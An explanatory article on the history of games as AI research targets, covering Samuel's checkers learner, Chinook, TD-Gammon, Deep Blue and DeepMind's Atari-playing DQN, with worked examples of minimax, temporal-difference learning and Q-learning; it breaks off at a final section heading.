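# Games as successive targets for AI, from checkers and chess to StarCraft

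## Why AI researchers set games as targets, and how to judge what each produced

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up one game after another as a target for their programs. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM published an account of a checkers program that improved with practice. TD-Gammon, also from IBM, taught itself to play backgammon at master level in the early 1990s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In 2015 DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought the year before, published a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. By the end of 2019 programs had also beaten professionals at no-limit poker, Dota 2 (a video game between two teams of five) and StarCraft II (a real-time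 war game). These efforts overlapped. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* explained how a computer might play chess in 1950, nine years before Samuel's paper, and computer scientists had wanted a strong Go program since the 1970s. When *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) surveyed the field, programs already outplayed the best humans at checkers, Othello and Scrabble, and were about level with the world champions at backgammon and chess.

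The programs' wins are easier to describe than what else the work produced. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) point out in *Student of Games* that Deep Blue could not play Go and Samuel's program could not play chess. Most of the celebrated programs were just as narrow, though the people who built them usually had aims beyond games.

### What made games attractive

Shannon conceded that a chess program was "perhaps of no practical importance", but hoped it would open a way into harder problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating between languages, making strategic decisions in simplified military operations, and orchestrating a melody. Chess suited this purpose because its moves and goal are exactly defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares and pieces fit a digital computer. Because people generally believe that good chess takes thought, a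 machine that played well would also force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

Samuel's reasons for choosing checkers have more to do with learning. A learning experiment needs a definite goal and some sign of progress towards it, such as the number of pieces each side has left. The experimenter has to know the rules, and Samuel remarked that many economically important problems don't meet this condition. There should be existing knowledge to test the learner against. There must also be no known recipe for perfect play, since a program could follow it without learning anything. Samuel preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him devote more of the effort to learning.

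Practice at a game is also quick. Samuel's program needed eight or ten hours of machine time to become a better player than he was. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a similar reason in Fast Company's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026), saying that a game is "a microcosm of something important in real life" that one can practise many times. The rules alone determine who won each round, so a program can collect its score millions of times without a human judge. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) adds that games conveniently vary in how many players they have and whether they hide information, so researchers can move from one kind of difficulty to another as their methods improve.

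The last attraction of games was that programs could be tested against people. John McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, valued chess because researchers can compare a program with people at every level of ability. The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (drosophila is the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work), puts more weight on the records and institutions around the game. Checkers, Nim and Go also had clear rules, but chess had an archive of games in a notation that was easy to enter into a computer, numerical ratings for players, regular tournaments and great prestige. The ratings let researchers show steady improvement in the 1970s, when there was little progress to show in other parts of AI and funders were losing patience.

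The same features also had drawbacks. In Ensmenger's account, tournaments rewarded fast search through enormous numbers of moves, which drew effort away from ideas that might have been useful outside chess. McCarthy had already complained that computer chess had become a sport and a commercial product, neither of which mainly produces scientific papers. A convenient benchmark can therefore change what people build, and a rising score may reflect work that is useful only for raising the score.

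### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed task with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A collection of Atari games became one. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (Risi and Preuss, 2020) describes how researchers tried many new learning algorithms on these games before trying them on robots. A *benchmark ladder* is a series of benchmarks in which researchers move to a harder one once AI systems master the last, as they moved from chess to Go.

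A *curriculum* is a sequence of tasks arranged to help a learner. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with Quick Chess, a set of small games for children. The first game uses only pawns on a five-by-five board, the next adds the king, and the last is full chess. What a child learns in one game carries over to the next. The paper also notes that people have built most curricula for learning programs by hand.

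The sequence of games from checkers to StarCraft is a *human-curated curriculum* in the sense that people chose the tasks and moved on as machines mastered them. An important difference from Quick Chess is that TD-Gammon did not start from what Samuel's program had learned, and AlphaGo did not start from Deep Blue. Researchers carried most of the knowledge from game to game, so the learner in this curriculum was the field as a whole.

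In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A program playing Breakout, the Atari game of knocking bricks out of a wall, receives points when it hits a brick, but nobody tells it which paddle movement was right. The program's *policy* is its rule for choosing a move in each position. The policy may be a set of probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of advancing a particular pawn. The *value* of a position is the total reward a player can expect from there onwards while following a given policy. If a win gives a reward of 1 and any other result gives 0, the value of a position is the chance of winning from it.

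People can also write a formula for a position's value by hand. Shannon's rough formula for chess counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way.

*Tree search* means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so the program assigns values to nine resulting positions. It then assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, which makes White's three moves worth +1, −7 and −6. White plays the first, even though another move might lead to a very good position if Black replied badly.

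A program cannot search all the way to the end of a chess game. With about 30 legal moves in a position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10<sup>120</sup>. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. The program therefore has to stop searching early and use its values to judge the positions it has reached. A good policy also helps by limiting the search to moves worth considering.

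Chess is a game of *perfect information*, in which both players see the whole state of the game. Backgammon is too, although its dice add chance. Poker is a game of *imperfect information*, because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. A poker player has to choose one action for all the situations that look identical to them, and consider what each bet reveals about their hand. Methods that work for games of perfect information can fail in poker, so it needed a separate line of research.

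*Self-play* means training a program on games against itself or its earlier versions. Samuel's program could play both sides, which Samuel found especially useful early in learning.

### The problem problem

Besides being convenient, self-play keeps giving a learner new problems to solve. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), by Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes, Marc Lanctot and Thore Graepel, all then at DeepMind, illustrates this with a person alone at a 19-by-19 Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to run stones all along the edge. Once a learner finds this by trial and error, it has nothing more to learn from the game. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, produces Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. White's stones and territory block Black's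 expansion, and every plan prompts a counter-plan.

Leibo and colleagues conclude from this that a learner can become only as clever as its environment demands. To make a lone learner more capable, researchers must keep giving it new environments that are more varied and difficult, and making these is slow work, much like designing video games. They call the work of supplying ever more interesting environments the *problem problem*.

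Their proposed solution is the *autocurriculum*, a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt to each other. When one player finds a winning strategy, the other must learn to counter it, and the first must then learn something new. Nobody outside the game designs these challenges. Self-play produces such a sequence with a single program. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent is always about as strong as it is, and it must repair each weakness it learns to exploit.

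An autocurriculum can also fail to produce improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favours rock, the opponent learns to play paper. The first player then learns to play scissors, the opponent switches to rock, and the two keep cycling without getting better. A program that forgets its old strategies can get stuck in the same kind of cycle in a richer game. Successful systems therefore usually train against a large and varied set of past versions as well as the latest one. Leibo and colleagues thought that Go and chess were rich enough for self-play to keep producing new ideas, but they answered "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula could solve the "problem problem" altogether.

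The Go example exaggerates the difference between one-player and two-player games. A one-player puzzle may be hard enough to occupy a learner for years, and a two-player game also has a limit to how well it can be played. Shannon observed that every chess position is in principle won, drawn or lost, so two perfect players would know the result before the first move. In Go and chess, that limit is just extremely far away. Adding a second player also doesn't change which game is being learned. However long AlphaGo trained against itself, it met only problems in Go. Self-play spared people from designing the lessons within a game, but they still had to choose the next game, such as poker or StarCraft.

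That work takes much less labour than it did in 2019. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games. Each took about half an hour, including several rounds of correction by a human player. They want a test that can keep growing, because fixed benchmarks quickly become too easy as models improve. People still chose where the games came from and what counted as a good one. Other experiments try to remove that human role too, by having learners generate their own challenges.

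### Five questions for each game

The same questions apply to every conquest in the sequence:

1. Who chose the target, and why?
2. What did people supply?
3. Could the trained program do anything else?
4. Did the method work elsewhere?
5. What did later general systems inherit?

The reasons for choosing a game matter because a game picked for publicity may reward different work from one picked to isolate a scientific difficulty. Readers can also easily overlook what people supplied to a program. Samuel's program learned how much weight to give various features of a position, but Samuel gave it the rules, an initial list of features, and the information that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had reversed the sign of the term for piece advantage, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. In other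 cases, people's contributions included records of expert games, practice opponents, or a reward that came more often than the final result.

People disagree about whether game-playing systems ever had "general capability" because the phrase can mean three things: that the finished program can do something new, that the procedure which produced it can produce other programs, or that later and broader systems use something it introduced. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, was general in some of these senses but not others. The same algorithm reached top strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), so the method transferred. However, it had to train from the start for each game, and the network that had learned chess was of no use at Go. The method also could not play poker. Schmid and colleagues later built on AlphaZero's combination of self-play, learned values and search, replacing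 the search with a kind that remains sound when information is hidden. The resulting single algorithm could play chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between reusing an algorithm and reusing trained weights, the numbers inside a network that hold what it has learned. DreamerV3, a later reinforcement learning system, handled more than 150 tasks with a single set of training settings, but learned a separate model and policy for each task. Gato used one network for Atari games, robotics and language. A further test of shared weights is whether the network can play a game it wasn't trained on. Developers trained one system on 41 Atari games, then trained it further on five others before testing it on those five. The results are some evidence that earlier training helped with new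 games, though weaker evidence than success without retraining would be.

A claim that a trained program "generalises" also means little unless the reader knows what changed in the new task and by how much. A new map usually keeps the controls and rules, while a new mode of the same game may alter the rewards or the opponents. Risi and Preuss report that a program that plays Breakout as well as a human expert fails completely if the paddle is a slightly different size or in a slightly different place.

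Inheritance is the hardest of the five to establish, because people easily credit a game with whatever came after it. DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, two years after the match against Lee Sedol. The success at Go may have given the laboratory confidence, money and experienced staff, but the order of events does not show that AlphaFold uses AlphaGo's methods. Similarity between methods is also weak evidence of inheritance. Navigation software searches through branching choices much as a chess program does, but A*, a search algorithm common in route-finding, came out of work on a robot named Shakey, according to the Computer History Museum.

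## Checkers, backgammon and chess, 1959 to 2007

Samuel's checkers player, TD-Gammon, Deep Blue and Chinook (the University of Alberta program that eventually solved checkers) all choose a move by scoring the positions it could lead to. They differ in how far ahead they look before scoring, and in whether people wrote the scoring formula or the program learned it. Samuel and Gerald Tesauro, who wrote TD-Gammon, wanted to study learning. The builders of Chinook and Deep Blue mainly wanted to win, and relied much more on search.

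### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, started with a basic player that could not learn. It looked ahead at least three plies (a ply is a move by one side), and further if a capture was pending, because a count of pieces halfway through an exchange is misleading. It never looked beyond 20 plies, and usually took about 30 seconds per move. It scored the position at the end of each line of play with a weighted sum. One term was the difference in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Another was mobility, the difference in the number of moves open to each side. If Black had nine moves to White's six and mobility had a weight of 4, mobility added 12 points to Black's score.

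In the simpler of Samuel's two learning methods, the program saved each position it met in play, along with the score it had calculated by looking ahead. If that score came from a three-ply search, and the program later met the position at the end of another three-ply search, it could use the stored score and in effect search six plies ahead. After games against itself, against people and from books, the program had about 53,000 positions on magnetic tape. It opened well and recognised many won and lost endings, but its middle game had barely improved. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice" and estimated that the middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions.

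The second method changed the weights in the scoring formula. Samuel set up two initially identical players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. On each move, Alpha compared the score saved from its previous turn with a new score obtained by looking ahead. If the saved score was +4 and the new one +10, the old formula had probably scored the position too low, so the terms that had counted in Alpha's favour needed more weight. The program kept a running record of how well each term's sign predicted the direction of these errors, and set the weights from that record.

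If Alpha won, Beta adopted its formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, to move it away from settings that small changes could no longer improve. Alpha used 16 terms at once and had 22 more in reserve. A term that kept predicting badly went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top replaced it.

In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its formula was unstable, with at least 20 different terms holding the largest weight at some point. Samuel found that Alpha learned the wrong things from its opponent's blunders and gave new terms too much influence on too little evidence. After he corrected these faults, Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because Beta now copied Alpha less often, partly through a programming error. But people who played the machine in the first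 series also noticed progress. They called it "tricky but beatable" after about 20 games and better than average by the end. It still had not learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a double corner.

Samuel refused to give the program standard openings because he wanted to see what it could learn. He supplied the list of terms because he found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. The learning rule favored a formula whose scores matched its own later scores, and a formula that merely counted the squares on the board would match perfectly but be useless for play. The fixed term for piece advantage kept the program from drifting toward such a formula.

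The trained program could only play checkers. Samuel expected the learning method to be useful elsewhere, but said it would need reprogramming for each new application. He contrasted it with networks of randomly connected switches that learn from reward and punishment. He thought such networks might lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off.

### Chinook and the solution of checkers

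Samuel estimated that following every path through a game of checkers would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries, even at three moves a nanosecond. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's group at Alberta worked out the result of perfect play without following most of those paths.

The group began Chinook in 1989 to try to win the world championship. The program combined deep search with a hand-tuned scoring formula and a database of solved endings. The champion, Marion Tinsley, beat Chinook in 1992. In 1994 they drew all six of their games before Tinsley, who was seriously ill, withdrew and the title passed to the program. Popular Science (2020) overstates the 1994 result when it writes that Chinook "clobbered" a champion.

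A computer builds an endgame database by working backwards from finished games. A player who cannot move has lost, so a position is a win if the player to move can leave the opponent with no moves. It is a loss if every move gives the opponent a won position. The computer applies these two rules repeatedly until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. It starts with very few pieces on the board and adds one at a time, so that captures always lead to positions it has already solved. By 2007 the database covered every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion of them. A program can look up the result of any of these positions instead of estimating it.

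To solve the whole game, Schaeffer's group also searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached positions in the database. Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions, far fewer than its possible sequences of moves, because many sequences reach the same position. The proof did not need all of those positions, because showing that Black can at least draw requires considering every move White might make, but only one good reply to each. The same argument shows that White can at least draw, so perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and Chinook could no longer lose.

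Learning played almost no part in solving checkers. Samuel had chosen the game partly because nobody knew a procedure for perfect play that a program could follow, and now one existed. The database was useful only for checkers, but the method of building it worked for other games, and chess programmers had been making endgame databases the same way for years.

### TD-Gammon

Deep search works badly in backgammon. There are 21 different rolls of two dice and about 20 legal moves for each, so every extra ply multiplies the number of positions by several hundred, compared with 30 to 40 in chess and 8 to 10 in checkers. A backgammon program therefore needs to judge positions well without looking far ahead.

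*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that learned this judgement from its own games. Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, had learned from records of expert play and won a computer championship in 1989. With TD-Gammon, he tested how far a program could get without those records.

Samuel's scoring formula was mostly a sum, so a well-placed piece earned the same bonus whatever else was on the board. TD-Gammon used a neural network, a layered formula with many adjustable weights that can make the value of one feature depend on others. In backgammon, for example, holding the seventh point from home is useful early because it blocks the opponent, but it becomes a liability once the player's other pieces are home. The network took a position as input and estimated each side's chances of a normal win and of a double-value win.

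During training, the network chose the moves for both players. It scored the position after each legal move and took the best. The weights were random at first, so the play was too, and a game could go on for thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After each move, a rule called *temporal-difference learning* shifted the weights so that the last estimate came closer to the next one. For a single output Y, such as White's chance of winning, the change in the weights w is

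w<sub>t+1</sub> − w<sub>t</sub> = α (Y<sub>t+1</sub> − Y<sub>t</sub>) × Σ<sub>k=1…t</sub> λ<sup>t−k</sup> ∇<sub>w</sub>Y<sub>k</sub>

α is a small number that sets how fast the program learns. The gradient ∇<sub>w</sub>Y<sub>k</sub> measures how much a small change in each weight would change the estimate for position k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier positions.

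Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network estimates White's chance of winning at 0.50 in the second position of a game and 0.60 in the third, a difference of 0.10. For one weight, the gradient was 0.4 in the first position and 0.2 in the second, and α is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. The sum is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the weight goes up by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.004. This change slightly raises the network's estimate of White's chance in both of the first two positions.

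At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. If the network gave White a 0.90 chance of winning and White won, the last difference is 0.10. This step ties the whole series of estimates to winning and losing. Samuel's learning rule also moved earlier scores towards later ones, but it didn't tie them to the game's result, so it needed the fixed term for pieces.

Tesauro's best network using only the raw position as input matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games. People had supplied the rules, the simulator and the board encoding, but no advice on good play. Tesauro also gave the versions that played champions Neurogammon's hand-made features as inputs, and later a two-ply search. Their decisions about doubling the stakes came from a 1970s formula and were not part of the training.

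TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, and version 2.0 lost seven points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 then lost a 40-game series by a single point to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, who was behind until the last game. Forty games is a small sample in a dice game, but Robertie also studied the program's play and thought it was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. The expert Kit Woolsey considered its judgement of complicated positions better than his own, though it made mistakes in simpler positions that a person could calculate.

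Backgammon experts also learned from TD-Gammon. For 30 years they had opened with a risky move called slotting when they rolled a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, but TD-Gammon rated a safer move higher. Robertie published its analysis in 1992, some players tried the safer move in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition.

### Why TD-Gammon's success did not spread

Tesauro's explanation starts with the dice, which kept forcing the program into positions it would not have chosen. Without dice, a program playing itself can settle into a narrow set of positions and learn a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had seen this in checkers and Go. Dice also help end backgammon games. Pieces move backwards only when the opponent hits them, so even random players eventually finish and the network gets a result to learn from. In some other games, random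 players could repeat moves forever.

Backgammon positions are also easier to evaluate than chess positions, because a small change in the position usually makes only a small change in the chance of winning. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one. Tesauro found that the network first learned simple rules, such as that exposed pieces are bad, and that these were enough to beat a typical beginner. He guessed that equally simple rules would help much less in chess and Go, where a piece's worth depends more on the pieces around it.

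None of this showed that the method must fail in other games. Programmers can add randomness to the starting positions or the choice of moves, and Tesauro reported encouraging early work on chess, Go and Othello. Still, no self-taught chess program came near champion level in the 1990s. AlphaZero later reached it with far more computing power, bigger networks and a tree search, so researchers could overcome the lack of dice.

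Tesauro suggested robot control and financial trading as uses beyond games. He noted that a computer can play as much backgammon as it needs to, but has only one market history from which to learn trading. He advised starting with problems that could be simulated.

### How chess programs search

Shannon's example of looking ahead stopped after Black's reply. The same procedure, called *minimax*, works at any depth. The next example adds a second move by White, with scores given from White's side.

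| White's move | Black's reply | Scores after White's two possible follow-ups | Better one for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | +3, +5 | +5 |
| A | second | −4, +2 | +2 |
| B | first | −1, 0 | 0 |
| B | second | not examined | not needed |

The program works from right to left. White would pick the better follow-up in each row, so Black's replies to A are worth +5 and +2. Black picks the second, which makes A worth +2. Black's first reply to B limits White to 0. The other reply could lower B's value but not raise it, since Black would choose it only if it were better for Black. White therefore plays A, and the program can skip the last row.

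Skipping such rows is called *alpha-beta pruning*, and it never changes the chosen move. According to the Computer History Museum, it can cut the moves a program has to consider at each turn from 38 to about six. Over six plies, that would reduce three billion positions to fewer than 50,000.

A search that stops at a fixed depth can miss what happens next. If the last move it examines is a queen taking a pawn, the program counts an extra pawn, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Chess programs therefore follow captures and other violent moves further before scoring a position, much as Samuel's program did.

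Shannon had described two ways to limit the search. A Type A program looks at every move to a certain depth, and a Type B program looks only at promising moves, as people do. Shannon preferred Type B and expected Type A programs to be slow and weak. Ensmenger recounts that programmers almost completely gave up on Type B after Chess 4.0, a Type A program that used minimax and alpha-beta pruning, won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s. Minimax was easy to program, and one version for home computers fitted into 1,024 bytes. It also tolerated mistakes, and played better on every faster computer without any new ideas. A Type B program sometimes threw out the best move before examining it.

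### Deep Blue

Deep Blue took this approach much further, with a more sophisticated search than its reputation suggests. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a computer with 30 processors that controlled 480 special chess chips. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the other 29, which searched a little deeper. The chips then searched the last four or five plies and scored the resulting positions. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so all 480 could in theory have examined about a billion. Because the work was divided inefficiently, the machine averaged 126 million a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match.

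In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine every line to a depth of about 12 plies. It followed some lines much further, perhaps to 40 plies, when one side's threats left the other with only one or two sensible replies. The designers wanted this because strong human players calculate such lines very deeply, and they accepted a general search about two plies shallower in exchange. So Deep Blue concentrated on important moves, as Shannon had wanted, but only after giving every alternative a basic check.

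The chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, most of which the team had created and weighted by hand. A rook, for instance, earned points according to whether pawns blocked its file, how close the file was to the centre, and whether the enemy king was nearby. If the blocking pawn could clear the file by capturing another pawn, the rook got about half the bonus for an open file. Campbell and colleagues say this detail was critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

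So much chess knowledge would have slowed an ordinary program down. Ensmenger cites evidence that chess programs played better the less they knew. This is probably because judging each position left less time to examine others. Deep Blue's chips took the same time to score a position however many patterns the team used, but nobody could add a new pattern once the chips were made.

The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, with help from three others, prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and Deep Blue checked each one overnight. For openings outside the book, the program consulted 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often and successfully. It also had databases for all endings with five or fewer pieces, but these made little difference in the match. The team had also prepared openings specially for Kasparov, but none of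 them came up.

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4 to 2 in February 1996. For the rematch in May 1997, the team more than doubled the number of chips and added over 1,500 patterns, many in response to weaknesses in the first match. Deep Blue won 3.5 to 2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

The Computer History Museum attributes Deep Blue's win mainly to a faster computer, running much the same software techniques as programs from 20 years before. Murray Campbell gave more credit to chess knowledge. In AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), he said that the added knowledge gave the machine better judgement, so Kasparov could not repeat his tricks of 1996. The team had spent most of the time between the matches on the scoring formula. But because the team changed both the speed and the knowledge, and the match lasted only six games, the result is not enough to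 determine how much each contributed. People had supplied nearly all of the knowledge, and Deep Blue did not learn from playing.

### What chess was supposed to teach

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an influential paper on computer chess in 1958, would have been disappointed by how Deep Blue won. They wanted a program to find good moves for the right reasons, and, as Ensmenger explains, they valued chess because building a chess program might reveal how people think. Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took almost forty, and the winning machine worked very differently from a human player.

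In 1965, the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of AI when he had to justify using expensive computer time on it. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, blamed tournaments for how computer chess had developed. He wrote that it was as if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

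McCarthy named three human abilities that programmers had neglected because raw speed won more games. People consider only the more promising moves. They recognise that a move which failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one, while chess programs rejected the same bad moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and think about each separately. His test case was a chessboard four times as wide. A person would play almost as well on it, but a program that treated the whole board as one problem could not search deeply.

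He wanted tournaments to strictly limit computation, for example to one second a move on identical machines, so that programmers would have to compete on ideas. He also knew why sponsors might be reluctant. In the 1970s he had told an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's work on checkmates could help computers recognise complex patterns in general. The official accepted this but asked that the student not mention the agency's support.

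Ensmenger makes a broader version of the argument. The use of real fruit flies also shaped genetics, because they made some questions about heredity easy to study while others, such as how embryos develop, got less attention. But geneticists later brought wild flies into the laboratory and used them to study whole populations. Computer chess did not broaden in this way, because its programmers kept refining minimax. Ensmenger blames chess less than the version of it that minimax created, in which a player needs no understanding as long as the search is fast enough.

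Both critics' accounts of what programmers worked on are well supported. Their claim that a different kind of computer chess would have taught the field much more is harder to test, since few people tried it for long. Later work on Go supported McCarthy's view that programs would have to be selective about moves. But he also thought it "absolutely necessary" to divide the board into parts, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a separate procedure for doing so.

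The match showed that a machine can play championship chess without thinking as people do. This was an important finding, though not the one Simon had hoped for, and many experts had not expected it so soon. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted that after the 1996 match he had told his students it would be many years before a computer could challenge the best players. He also noticed how quickly people now insisted that Deep Blue was not really intelligent and had no bearing on the future of AI.

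### What IBM and other researchers took from the work

Deep Blue had no use beyond chess. Its chips generated moves with circuits laid out as an eight-by-eight board, so they could not have played checkers or done office work. IBM retired the machine within months. The company gained immediate publicity, and McCarthy suspected that big companies found publicity an easier reason than research to pay for chess. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) notes that Deep Blue's designers avoided speculating about the future of AI in their paper. Newspapers and magazines were less careful, and one article imagined machines with consciousness and free will. TD-Gammon had learned far more for itself than Deep Blue, but had attracted little attention from the general press. IBM kept TD-Gammon's trained weights secret and used the program to help sell an operating system.

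One learning method passed from backgammon to chess inside IBM. Tesauro had taught Neurogammon with *comparison training*, in which a program adjusts its scoring until the expert's move scores higher than the alternatives. The Deep Blue team used the same technique on the weights for the pawns that shelter a king. It showed that their hand-set values were too low, and they raised them before the 1997 match. Campbell and colleagues report some evidence that this improved the machine's play, though it was a small part of Deep Blue.

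Chess programmers elsewhere gained more from shared software than from IBM's hardware. They exchanged techniques at tournaments, including alpha-beta pruning, ways of storing positions already searched, and *iterative deepening*, which repeats a search one ply deeper each time so that a good move is ready whenever the clock runs out. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, thought that a newer chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 to 2 on an ordinary personal computer with no special chip.

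## Atari: one learning method for dozens of games

Deep Blue only had to play chess, so its team could build in anything they knew about the game. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) wanted a test on which such preparation would not help. They argued that a handful of familiar problems is a poor test of general ability, because researchers fit their methods to those problems and nobody counts the expert work needed to move a method to a new one. Three of the four worked at the University of Alberta, where Schaeffer's group had solved checkers.

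Bellemare and colleagues' software connects a learning program to games for the Atari 2600, a console that went on sale in 1977 and had over 500 games, including shooting, puzzle and sports games. The program receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and picks one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score. On a modern computer the games run at up to 100 times their normal speed. Bellemare and colleagues also liked that other people had designed the games for human players, so AI researchers could not shape the tasks to suit their own methods.

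"The Arcade Learning Environment" proposed that researchers tune a method on a few games and then test it, ideally only once, on games not used for tuning. It used five games for tuning and 50 others, drawn at random, for testing. The split was useful immediately, because it showed that one method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the rest. Learning programs beat simple baselines, such as pressing buttons at random, in 40 of the 55 games. In Tennis, the best policy was to do nothing, which avoided losing points. Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores dangerous rooms, seemed to need far more planning than any of the methods could manage.

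### How the deep Q-network learns

Those early programs relied on features designed by people, such as which colours appeared in which part of the screen, whereas DeepMind's *deep Q-network*, or DQN, learned its own features. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) explains that DQN received only the pixels, the available actions and the score, and that the network design and settings were the same for every game.

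Unlike TD-Gammon, DQN could not use the game's rules to work out where each move would lead, so it estimated the value of each action directly. The *action value* Q(x, a) is the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a on screen x and chooses the best actions from then on. The program multiplies each reward by a *discount factor* γ, such as 0.99, for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

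The network's input is the last four frames, shrunk and converted to greyscale. A single frame would not show which way a ball is moving. The network outputs one number for each action. The program usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes takes a random one in case it works better.

DeepMind's system stores the screen, action, reward and next screen from each step in a *replay memory*, and trains on random samples from it. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a network that learned only from the latest ones would keep adjusting to whatever was happening at that moment. When DeepMind switched replay off, the system performed much worse.

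For each sampled step, the program calculates a target y and moves its estimate towards it:

y = r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(x′, a′; w<sup>−</sup>)

w<sub>new</sub> = w + α (y − Q(x, a; w)) ∇<sub>w</sub>Q(x, a; w)

Here r is the reward, x′ is the next screen, w is the set of network weights, and α sets the speed of learning, as it did in TD-Gammon. The weights w<sup>−</sup> belong to the *target network*, an older copy of the network that the program replaces only occasionally. If the program used the current weights on both sides, every update would also change the target, and errors could grow.

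In an example with made-up numbers, the program moves the paddle left in Breakout and the ball knocks out a brick, for a reward of 1. For the next screen, the target network estimates 3.0 for moving left, 4.0 for staying still and 2.0 for moving right. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.0 = 4.96. If the current network valued the move at 4.46, its estimate was 0.50 below the target. With α at 0.1, a weight with a gradient of 0.2 increases by 0.1 × 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.01. If the game had ended on that step, the target would have been the reward alone.

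By repeating this update, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the Breakout wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and knocked out bricks.

### What the 2015 result covered

DeepMind tested DQN on 49 games. It beat earlier learning methods on 43 of them, and on more than half it reached at least 75 per cent of the level of a professional games tester. On this scale, random play counts as 0 and the tester's score as 100:

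100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

DQN trained a separate network from scratch for each of 49 games, and each network could play only its own game. Only the learning method carried over between games, though this took much less human work than the reprogramming Samuel had expected his method to need. People still had to write code for each game to find the score and recognise the end of play.

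Kumaran and Hassabis hoped that such algorithms would eventually help with climate science, medicine and genomics. The Atari results were little evidence for that, because these fields have no emulator in which a program can quickly make millions of attempts. The two also pointed out that a person who starts playing Breakout already knows how balls bounce. This is one reason to treat claims of "human level" play with care. Canaan and colleagues go further, arguing that no comparison of people and programs on a game can be completely fair.

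### The games that DQN's successors could not learn

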